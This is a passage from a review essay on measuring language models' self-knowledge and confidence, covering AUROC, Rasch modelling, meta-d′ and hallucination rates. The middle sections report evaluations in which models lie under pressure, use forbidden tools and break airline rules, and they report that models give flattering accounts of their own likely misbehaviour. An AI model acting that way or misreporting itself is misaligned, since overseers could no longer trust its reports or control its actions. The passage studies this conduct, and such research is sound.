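The AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. If the model's chances were 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, the same forecaster would score only 0.70. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, found this pattern in real ratings. They had 12 models rate their confidence and several other aspects of their work on tasks from eight subject areas. The ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better in areas where a model's accuracy varied more from task to task, with a correlation of about 0.5. A high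 AUROC on a benchmark that mixes trivial and impossible tasks is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge. (The errand choice test for stroke patients avoids this difficulty confound.)

### Separating ability from difficulty

The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for use in educational testing, gives each test-taker a number for ability (θ) and each question a number for difficulty (b), both on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them:

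P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Researchers estimate all the numbers together from a table of who got which questions right. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, did this for 20 language models and 100 medical questions. They counted each model five times, once for each of five styles of instruction, to have enough test-takers. GPT-5 had an ability of 1.68 and Gemini 2.5 Flash one of 0.22, which gives these chances of a right answer:

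| Difficulty of the question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 55% |
| 1 | 66% | 31% |
| 3 | 21% | 6% |

Gemini's chances are lower on every question, but the order of the questions from easiest to hardest is the same for both models. If the Rasch model were exactly right, every pair of models would share this order. A forecaster who knew the difficulties could then achieve the best possible AUROC for any model, without knowing which one it was. Information about a model's own ability would improve only the average level of its forecasts, which affects bias. Discrimination requires self-knowledge only when models depart from the Rasch model, for example when one of them is unusually good at pharmacology and bad at anatomy.

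Chen and colleagues also showed the models their own answers and asked for the probability that each was wrong. They scored these estimates against the Rasch model's probabilities, with lower scores being better. Telling the models how often the whole group could be expected to miss each question improved the scores considerably, although the models' ability had not changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 4.13 to 1.59, while GPT-5's, which started at 1.06, improved only slightly.

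This is a useful way to make a model's warnings more reliable, but the improvement came from information about the questions. The score also cannot reward the most specific kind of self-knowledge. A model that correctly expected to fail a particular easy question would score worse for it, because the Rasch probability depends only on the model's general ability and the question's difficulty.

### Nine evaluations and twelve model entries

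In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with predictions that require no self-knowledge. They tested six smaller models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running each leading model with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

Only one of their nine evaluations, Capability, measures success, using multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other eight measure behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a right answer when the user objects, lies under pressure, uses a forbidden tool or breaks an airline's rules for a persistent customer. For these eight, the counterpart of difficulty is how strongly a situation tends to produce the behaviour in AI models in general.

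Each evaluation has several conditions. In the Capability evaluation, each condition is a subject, such as physics, and the model's rate is the share of 20 questions it gets right. Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predicted rates with the measured rates across conditions. Like the AUROC, a correlation is unaffected by a general tendency to predict too high or too low.

Models that saw only a description of the situation predicted their own rates barely better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.04. Seeing their own measured rates in other conditions raised the correlation to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. The models also predicted their own rates no better from their own records than from another model's.

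The models did best when they saw the exact questions or scenarios. The table gives the correlations for that version, with four of the evaluations shown separately:

| Source of the prediction | Capability | Demographic bias | Airline rules | Forbidden tools | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.40 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
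| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Other models' actual results, averaged | 0.83 | 0.31 | −0.09 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

On average, asking a model about AI agents in general gave predictions as accurate as asking it about itself. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was more accurate still, but this comparison is slightly unfair because averaging many forecasts cancels out some of their errors. The average would probably beat a single forecast even if each model knew a little about itself.

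A fairer test is to compare one model's answers with both its own behaviour and the behaviour of other models. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, so they predicted other models almost as well as they predicted the model that gave them.

### When a null result is informative

A model cannot show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike. To find out how much there was to predict, Blandfort and Pawar first had to account for chance. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each physics question, the share it answers in a set of 20 will typically differ from 70% by about ten percentage points, so even a perfect forecaster could not expect a correlation of 1. They simulated repeated measurements to estimate the highest correlation such a forecaster could expect, which they call the noise ceiling. This ceiling is the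 square root of the reliability of the measured rates. They excluded every case with a reliability below 0.5.

If other models' results correlate at r with a model's own and the ceiling is c, the share of the predictable variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (r / c)²

On Capability, r was 0.83 and the share was about 4%, so a forecaster with perfect self-knowledge could have reached a ceiling of about 0.85. One who knew only how other models had done could have reached 0.83, and no experiment of this size could distinguish the two. The models predicted themselves (0.43) about as well as they predicted AI in general (0.40), which we would expect whether or not they know themselves. Both figures are far below 0.83, so the models were also not very good at judging which subjects are hard for AI.

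The 4% may be too low. The simulation draws each of a model's 20 answers at random, with a fixed chance of being right. But every model answered the same 20 questions, and a model that reliably knows 14 of the answers would get 14 again. If luck played no part, the ceiling would be 1 and the share would be 1 − 0.83², or 31%. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank the evaluations, and Capability would probably still rank near the bottom.

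Models differed much more when they acted as agents. In the airline evaluation, a model plays a customer service agent while a simulated customer presses for something the rules forbid. Other models' results did not help predict which rules a given model would break (−0.09), and the model-specific share was about 97%. A model that knew its own weaknesses could therefore make predictions that general knowledge of AI agents would not allow. This makes the low self-prediction correlation of 0.11 better evidence that models don't know their own weaknesses.

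This evidence is still fairly weak. The airline test had only seven conditions, so a single model's correlation could easily fall anywhere between −0.75 and 0.75 by chance. The models also saw only the opening of a conversation that could run to 40 steps, so they may have failed to predict the customer's behaviour rather than their own. A model may also be unable to report some of the traits that distinguish it from other models, however stable those traits are.

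The evaluation of demographic bias provides stronger evidence. Models decided whether people should get things like a loan or parole, and predicted how their decisions would differ between groups of applicants. The model-specific share was again large, there were 33 conditions, and the models saw all the relevant information. Their predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI in general (both scored 0.26). However, Blandfort and Pawar included only seven of the twelve entries, because the other five did not behave consistently enough.

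One of their results, however, could reflect a little self-knowledge. After they controlled for other models' results, self-predictions based on the exact questions still correlated slightly with behaviour, at 0.12 on average. The correlation was 0.15 for demographic bias and 0.21 for giving in to a user's objections. But the predictions could also reflect a feature of the questions that affects AI models in general and that the other eleven entries happened not to capture.

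Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, the leading models' self-predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the smaller models. The leading models' self-predictions also matched the smaller models' behaviour about as well as they matched the leading models' own.

### Flattering answers about oneself

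The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted more favorable rates than they did for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they saw only a description and nine points lower when they saw the exact scenarios. On Capability, where a high rate is good, they rated themselves higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, but the 15-point difference has a margin of error of only about four points.

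In the evaluation with forbidden tools, the models seem to have known more about their behaviour than their flattering predictions about themselves showed. Their predictions about AI agents in general correlated at 0.43 with their own behaviour, but their predictions about themselves correlated at only 0.06, because they nearly always denied that they would use the tools. Similarly, some of Marcel and colleagues' stroke patients were realistic about what the examiner could do if paralysed as they were, but not about what they could do themselves.

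The models may have predicted their misbehaviour correctly but withheld the prediction. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which the model reports only how many of the actions on a list it would take, not which ones. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the harmful action estimates how often the model predicts it would take that action. For the six smaller models, these rates had no correlation with behaviour. This is some evidence that the models were not simply withholding correct predictions, although a model could also leave the harmful action out of its count.

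### Ratings of effort and ability

Models may have more information about their own performance than their predictions show, and perhaps researchers should ask about something other than confidence. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models answer a question, then rate from 1 to 10 how much effort it had taken, how able they were to solve it and how confident they were of the answer. The effort and ability ratings often separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence rating did. In the leading companies' models, the best rating had an AUROC about ten percentage points higher than confidence on standard tasks and seven points higher on hard ones.

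To check whether the ratings merely reflected difficulty, the researchers had a model outside the study, Claude Opus 4.7, rate how hard each question was for a language model and for a college graduate. They then measured how much each self-rating improved a statistical prediction of which answers were right, once the prediction already included something else. Their measure, McFadden's pseudo-R², is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows the improvement on the standard tasks:

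| Already included in the prediction | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 0.097 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Difficulty for a college graduate | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Difficulty for a language model | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the ratings largely keep their predictive value, and the remaining contribution is statistically significant in most models. But effort has lost more than nine-tenths of its contribution, along with its advantage over confidence.

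Some of that loss was unavoidable because a model's chance of success depends heavily on difficulty, so even perfect self-ratings would add less once difficulty was in the prediction. The remaining 0.008 could come from self-knowledge or from errors in Claude Opus 4.7's difficulty estimates. The average results of many other models would control for difficulty better than one model's estimates.

Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, with a correlation of −0.45 between size and effort on the standard tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take this as a sign that the ratings depend on the model as well as the task. In the terms of the Rasch model, the ratings would then carry some information about a model's own ability. With only 12 models, though, the correlation could also arise because different companies' models use the scale differently.

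The second property suggests that effort ratings reflect how difficult the tasks are. When the researchers ranked the standard tasks by each model's average effort rating, the agreement between models was 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. For confidence, it was 0.57. If effort ratings mainly reflected each model's own strengths and weaknesses, the effort rankings should have differed more.

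### Uncertainty about problems a model gets right

A model's uncertainty can also be used to estimate how hard a problem is for other models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics. For each model, they defined a problem's difficulty as the share of the other seven that got it wrong. They then compared that difficulty with several signs of the model's own uncertainty, such as whether it kept giving the same answer when they reworded the problem.

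For example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered E to a problem about complex numbers that most of the other models got wrong. On seven rewordings of the problem, it chose E twice, chose A three times and gave no usable answer twice. Of the 21 pairs of these answers, one pair agreed on E and three agreed on A. The other 17 did not agree, so the inconsistency is 17/21, or 0.81.

Among problems that a model answered correctly, its signs of uncertainty were still related to difficulty:

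| Sign of uncertainty | Correlation with difficulty for other models |
|---|---|
| Length of the solution | 0.54 |
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.49 |
| Variety of answers when asked repeatedly | 0.44 |
| Average uncertainty about each next word | 0.14 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that these signs contain information about difficulty beyond whether the model is right. If so, a model may be uncertain about a problem because it is hard for models in general, even when it will solve it. But a model that gets a problem right once may not solve it reliably. Qwen3-8B chose the right answer to only two of the seven rewordings, so its uncertainty about that problem was justified. Even a model whose confidence exactly matched its own chance of success would be less certain about harder problems among those it happened to get right. To tell whether the signs reflect general difficulty or the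 model's own chance of success, researchers would have to compare problems that the model solves equally often over many attempts.

The link with difficulty was weaker when the models stated their confidence as a number. Across all problems, whether answered correctly or not, their stated uncertainty correlated with difficulty at 0.39 in one collection and 0.29 in the other. Direct ratings of difficulty correlated somewhat more strongly, at 0.47 and 0.39.

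The study also found that people and models do not always have trouble with the same problems. How hard problems were for the eight models correlated with how hard they were for people at only 0.35 and 0.54. Controlling for human difficulty therefore leaves much of the difficulty for models uncontrolled.

### Passing a question to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided ratings by adapting experiments in which animals can show uncertainty by opting out of a trial. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then gets other questions and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate, with the aim of getting as many right as possible for the team. A model that can tell what it doesn't know should pass along the questions it would get wrong.

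Ackerman had already given each model the same questions in an ordinary test. To rule out difficulty as a confound, Ackerman compared questions that were alike in subject, length and other visible features and, for the scientific questions, in how difficult people had rated them. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess of what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer.

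Many of the models still passed on more of the questions they had got wrong in the ordinary test. The link was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. Few models showed it on all four sets. Newer models generally did better.

This test is strict because a model can use its confidence well and still choose badly if that confidence doesn't reliably reflect what it knows. Ackerman therefore also measured each model's uncertainty by how evenly it had spread its probability over the possible answers in the ordinary test. Giving four options 25% each, for example, shows much more uncertainty than giving one option 97%. In the best model, uncertainty had a correlation of nearly 0.5 with passing a question on. The correlation could have been stronger if some models had not been reluctant to use even a teammate with a perfect record.

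These results are better evidence of self-knowledge than a raw AUROC, but the controls mostly capture how hard a question looks or how hard it is for people. None of them would reveal that a model was only recognising questions on which language models in general do badly.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game is harder to win just by judging how difficult a question is. The model is shown a question from the ordinary test again and told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating the answer, it has to work out what it would have said, and an estimate of the question's difficulty doesn't help with that.

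Models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so Ackerman also told them that their earlier response had been lost and asked them to choose again. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after that message and 40% after learning that it was wrong. The increase is 20 points out of a possible 80, or 25%. Some recent models gave new answers more often when told they had been wrong, but several of them may have done so for other reasons, such as answering more erratically. None of the alternative explanations that Ackerman tested could account for the GPT models' results. The effect was modest, but it is some of the best evidence that a model's choices can depend on information about itself.

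Blandfort and Pawar found almost no self-knowledge, and their explanation may reconcile the two studies. A model's answer to one question depends on a calculation it can carry out when it sees the question. How often it gives in to users across a subject depends on many separate calculations, none of which contains the rate. A model could therefore predict whether it is about to get a question wrong without being able to predict what kind of questions it tends to get wrong.

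### Training models to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers. As a control, they trained a second model on the first one's behaviour, and the first model predicted its own answers better than the second did. They took this as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

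The control is inconclusive because the second model could learn from only a limited number of examples. Blandfort and Pawar argue that the actual behaviour of other models is a stronger comparison. They also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. The models learned to predict their own behaviour in the kinds of situation the training covered, but this ability did not transfer to other evaluations or to different forms of the question.

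Training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. Suppose a model gives in to 40% of users' objections and learns to predict 40%, but the training lowers the real rate to 25%. Its prediction now fits its behaviour before training, much as patients with Alzheimer's disease may describe themselves as they were before the illness. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training, and a second round of training could change it again.

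In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained models to report whether they knew the answers to trivia questions. For each question, they asked the model for its answer in one conversation and whether it knew the answer in another, and rewarded it when its report matched whether its answer was correct. Training raised Qwen2.5 3B's ability to tell known answers from unknown ones (d′) from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.94.

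The d′ score corrects for a habit of always saying yes, but not for difficulty, so the model could just have learned which trivia are obscure. Park and colleagues addressed this by teaching a model invented facts before the training on trivia. They report that the trivia training also made it better at recognising which invented facts it knew, although it had never practised doing so with them. An invented fact has no general difficulty, because a model can know it only if someone has taught it. Invented facts are therefore a very good test of self-knowledge, provided questions about the facts the model learned look just like questions about those it did not.

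Researchers could apply the same idea to ordinary tasks by choosing those on which two models differ. Suppose model A reliably solves 20 tasks that model B always fails, and B reliably solves another 20 that A always fails. If A predicts a 75% chance of success on the first set and 60% on the second, while B predicts the reverse, each model's predictions partly reflect its own abilities. If both make A's predictions, those predictions reflect only the tasks. The researchers would have to test each model on every task many times before choosing the two sets, since a difference after a single attempt could be due to luck.

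## How the way of asking shapes a model's stated confidence

A model's stated confidence depends partly on the rating scale. Dai and Wang (2026) tested this in *Beyond 0–100* with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, they rated their confidence as a whole number from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty). Dai and Wang then repeated the questions with other scales. Because the models gave their ratings after answering, the experiment measures how well they recognise errors they have already made rather than how well they predict them.

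### Favourite numbers

On the standard scale, each model's three most-used numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of its answers, and Gemini gave 100 for 68%.

This response style affects bias. GPT-5.2 was right only 85% of the time when it gave a confidence of 95. The style also limits discrimination, because answers with the same rating can't be ranked against each other. Of every 100 answers, Gemini got about 78 right and 22 wrong. It gave 68 of the 100 the maximum rating, and 79% of those were right (54 right, 14 wrong). No right answer could be rated above those 14 wrong ones, so even if Gemini had ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.6.

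The paper reports an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, and its exact discrimination scores need checking. The tendency to use a few numbers is easier to believe, because other researchers have seen it too. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers to one set of questions. A few impossible tasks, like the VATA-M's check questions for patients, would help show whether such a model ever gives a low number.

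The preference for round numbers persists on unusual scales. When Dai and Wang asked models for a number from 3 to 38, multiples of five made up 58% to 68% of the ratings, although only seven of the 36 possible numbers are. One model, Qwen3-30B, gave a number well outside the range 21% of the time.

Dai and Wang suspect that models often give round numbers because these are common in their training text. They found that the probability two models assigned to multiples of five correlated at more than 0.9 with how often the models gave such numbers. But those same probabilities determine a model's output, so the correlation is almost inevitable and doesn't show why round numbers are more probable.

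### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

Dai and Wang scored the ratings mainly with meta-d′, which psychologists designed to separate discrimination from bias and task performance. Meta-d′ builds on d′, a measure of how well someone does a task with two possible answers.

Suppose a model has to decide whether someone has deleted the word "the" from a sentence. It answers "deleted" for 84% of the sentences with a deletion and for 16% of the intact ones. To calculate d′, researchers convert each rate to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtract:

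d′ = z(0.84) − z(0.16) = 1 − (−1) = 2

A habit of answering "deleted" raises both rates, so in theory it leaves d′ unchanged.

The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence, and that the model answers "deleted" if the evidence is above a threshold. Evidence far from the threshold justifies high confidence. An ideal judge, whose confidence depends only on this distance, would get these results:

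| d′ | Right answers | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

The judge uses the evidence perfectly in every row, so the AUROC rises only because the task gets easier. A higher AUROC therefore doesn't by itself show better self-knowledge.

Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model's d′ is 2 and its meta-d′ is 1.6, the ratio meta-d′/d′ is 0.8, so its ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal judge with a d′ of 1.6. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the available evidence.

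*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this standard version to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. They did three two-choice tasks, including the one with the deleted word, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The models' ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

The AUROCs mostly followed task performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and d′ across the nine model-task combinations. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the ratio did not. These models probably had higher AUROCs on some tasks because they were better at those tasks, but someone who looked only at the AUROC would have concluded that they knew themselves better on them.

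Servajean and Servajean cite recent evidence that the ratio is not fully independent of task performance or of a general tendency towards high confidence. The ratio also doesn't remove the difficulty confound.

### What changing the scale did

Dai and Wang use a nonstandard version of the ratio. Most of their questions had four options or an open answer, so there was no two-choice decision from which to calculate d′. They instead define both d′ and meta-d′ by comparing how often right and wrong answers received high confidence. Because both are measures of confidence, their ratio cannot correct for task performance.

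The published figures support this concern. They imply a d′ of about 2 for all six models, although the models' accuracy ranged from 68% to 81%. Dividing by d′ therefore does little more than halve the score. Their meta-d′ is still usable as a measure of discrimination at one cut-off. These are the averages for the six models:

| Scale | Meta-d′ | Ratio to d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.36 | 0.71 |
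| 0–10 | 1.47 | 0.78 |
| 0–20 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| 0–50 | 1.51 | 0.78 |
| 0–100 | 1.53 | 0.77 |
| 20–100 | 1.50 | 0.76 |
| 60–100 | 1.14 | 0.58 |
| 0–97 | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| 0–73 | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 3–38 | 1.12 | 0.57 |

Every model scored best on the scale from 0 to 20, which Dai and Wang recommend, but the gain over the standard scale was small. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92. The scale from 60 to 100 lowered scores by much more than this, because the models did not spread their ratings over the new range. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points on the standard scale but only about three on the scale from 60 to 100.

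The scoring may have caused part of the loss. Dai and Wang rescale every rating to run from 0 to 1, then count it as high if it is above a fixed cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. A cut-off of 0.9 is equivalent to a rating of 90 on the standard scale, but 96 on the scale from 60 to 100. Suppose an invented model ignores the change and gives the same ratings on both scales:

| Rating | Right answers | Wrong answers |
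|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 4 |
| 95 | 30 | 6 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |

On the standard scale, ratings of 95 and 100 both count as high, so 70 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones are rated high. The score is z(0.875) − z(0.5), or 1.15. On the narrower scale, only 100 counts as high, and the score is z(0.5) − z(0.2), or 0.84. This is a drop of about a quarter, the same as the average in Dai and Wang's results, even though the ratings are identical and the AUROC is 0.73 in both cases.

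The real models' ratings bunched together more on the narrower scale, so some of the loss is probably genuine. AUROCs for every scale would show how much, but Dai and Wang report them only for the standard one. The same problem affects the comparison between short scales. With a cut-off of 0.9, only the top number counts as high on the scales from 0 to 5 and 0 to 10, while 19 and 20 both count on the scale from 0 to 20. The evidence that models should rate themselves from 0 to 20 is therefore weak, but the results are a good reason not to compare one model's ratings on one scale with another model's on a different scale.

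### An alternative based on information

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, argues that meta-d′ is undefined for open questions, which involve no two-choice decision. Cacioli instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known:

meta-I₂ᵣ = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the initial uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and I is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces it. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, so H is 1 bit. It is confident about 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and unsure about the other 50, of which 10 are right. Within each group, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits, so I is 0.28 bits and the score is 28%.

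Cacioli tested four small models on trivia questions, using the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the model's confidence. Scores on the measure ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for the basic version of Llama-3. The measure doesn't assume bell-curve distributions and works for any kind of question. But it corrects only for the overall success rate, not for how much evidence the task provides, and correcting for that evidence is the main purpose of the standard ratio. It also ignores direction, so a model that was confident only when it was wrong would get a perfect score. It ranked the four models in the same order as the AUROC, so there is little reason yet to prefer it to that more familiar measure.

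The paper's revisions give a better reason to check the reference standard. The first version, from March 2026, used meta-d′, and a later one replaced it with the information measure. Cacioli then found that the automatic marking had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's because it didn't recognise right answers inside longer sentences. After the July correction, Mistral fell from the highest score to the third-highest of four. The earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. Faulty marking can distort the measured self-knowledge of a model that gives long answers, much as a carer's stress can make a patient seem less aware.

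### Guessing and declining

Models can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from a firm that compares AI models, tests factual knowledge and lets models decline. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions with open answers. The firm calculates a "hallucination rate":

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

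At the end of October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, so it rarely gave a wrong answer when it did not give the right one. In November, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort was 59%, which means that most of its responses that weren't right were wrong answers.

This looks like a large difference in self-knowledge, but a difference in willingness to answer could produce it too. Suppose a model would get 600 of 1,000 questions right if it answered them all. Its confidence separates these from the other 400 fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86, and follows a bell curve in each group. The model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold:

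| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 578 | 300 |
| Wrong answers | 247 | 27 |
| Questions declined | 175 | 673 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |

The model's self-knowledge is the same in both columns. With the high threshold, it avoids most wrong answers but also withholds half of the right ones. The hallucination rate doesn't measure this loss, because a declined question counts the same whether or not the model would have answered it correctly. A model that declined everything would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. This may mean only that the model declines nearly every question.

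The hallucination rate is still useful to people who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. It is more informative alongside accuracy and the firm's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so 22% of its answers were wrong and it declined or only partly answered the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that about 59% were right and 5% wrong. Its higher net score, despite fewer right answers, reflects well on its choice of when to answer but doesn't directly measure discrimination.

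Comparing two versions of a model can provide better evidence. The hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Yet Artificial Analysis gives almost the same accuracy for both, 56% and 55%. Wrong answers must have fallen by about 16 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by only one. If the newer model had declined more questions at random, it would also have lost many right answers. It probably declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, although it may also have learned new facts that made up for right answers it withheld.

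Researchers could determine whether a model had good reason to decline questions by making it answer them. If it got most of them wrong, it did, but if it got half of them right, it was mainly being cautious.

The threshold also depends on the instructions. Servajean and Servajean told the models they tested that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk, and in most cases the models gave that answer less often. GPT-5 did so on all three tasks. A hallucination rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and might change considerably if the user warned the model that mistakes could have serious consequences.

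### Stated numbers, token probabilities and decisions

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a numerical rating, looking up the probability it assigned to its chosen answer (its token probability), or seeing whether it stands by the answer. If all three reflected the same self-knowledge, they should mostly agree. Kumaran compared them in four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, without step-by-step reasoning. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence, without knowing that it would later have to either show its answer to a user or abstain.

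Two sets of questions gave eight combinations of model and test. The last column shows how much better each measure predicted the later decision than it predicted whether the answer was right:

| Measure of confidence | AUROC for right and wrong answers | Median advantage in predicting the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, in ten labelled grades | 0.53–0.65 | 0.13 |
| Stated, from 0 to 100 | 0.51–0.68 | 0.20 |
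| Token probability | 0.62–0.80 | 0.02 |

(The median for the second row leaves out the case in which Gemma 4 nearly always said 100.)

Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model would keep its answer or abstain. These decisions were a poor guide to correctness, since the models abstained only 3 to 22 percentage points more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For a yes/no decision, that is equivalent to an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.61.

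When Kumaran used all the measures together to predict abstention, 35% to 56% of what they explained was common to several of them. Kumaran then removed from the labelled ratings whatever they shared with token probabilities. What remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The part of stated confidence that token probabilities do not capture therefore seems to contain little information about whether the answer is right.

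*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the two together predicted abstention better than either did alone.

Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses a model's readiness to commit to its answer. A general bias in favour of its own work could also raise both the rating and the chance that the model keeps its answer. Models tend to describe themselves more favourably than they describe AI in general. In either case, agreement between a model's rating and its later decision is weak evidence that the rating is accurate, just as agreement between a clinician's rating and a questionnaire score is weak evidence if both are based on the same caregiver's account.

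Kumaran used Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining, to predict whether it would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94. The same activity predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Changing that activity along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained, so the link between stated confidence and abstention does not come only from wording two replies consistently.

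Token probabilities are less useful in models that reason before answering. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final version, so the probability may be close to 100% even if the reasoning was shaky. In four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make with reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did. Stated confidence still predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. For many current models, then, stated confidence is both the easiest measure for users to obtain and the most practical, but a high value may be a better sign that the model will stand by its answer than that users should rely on it.
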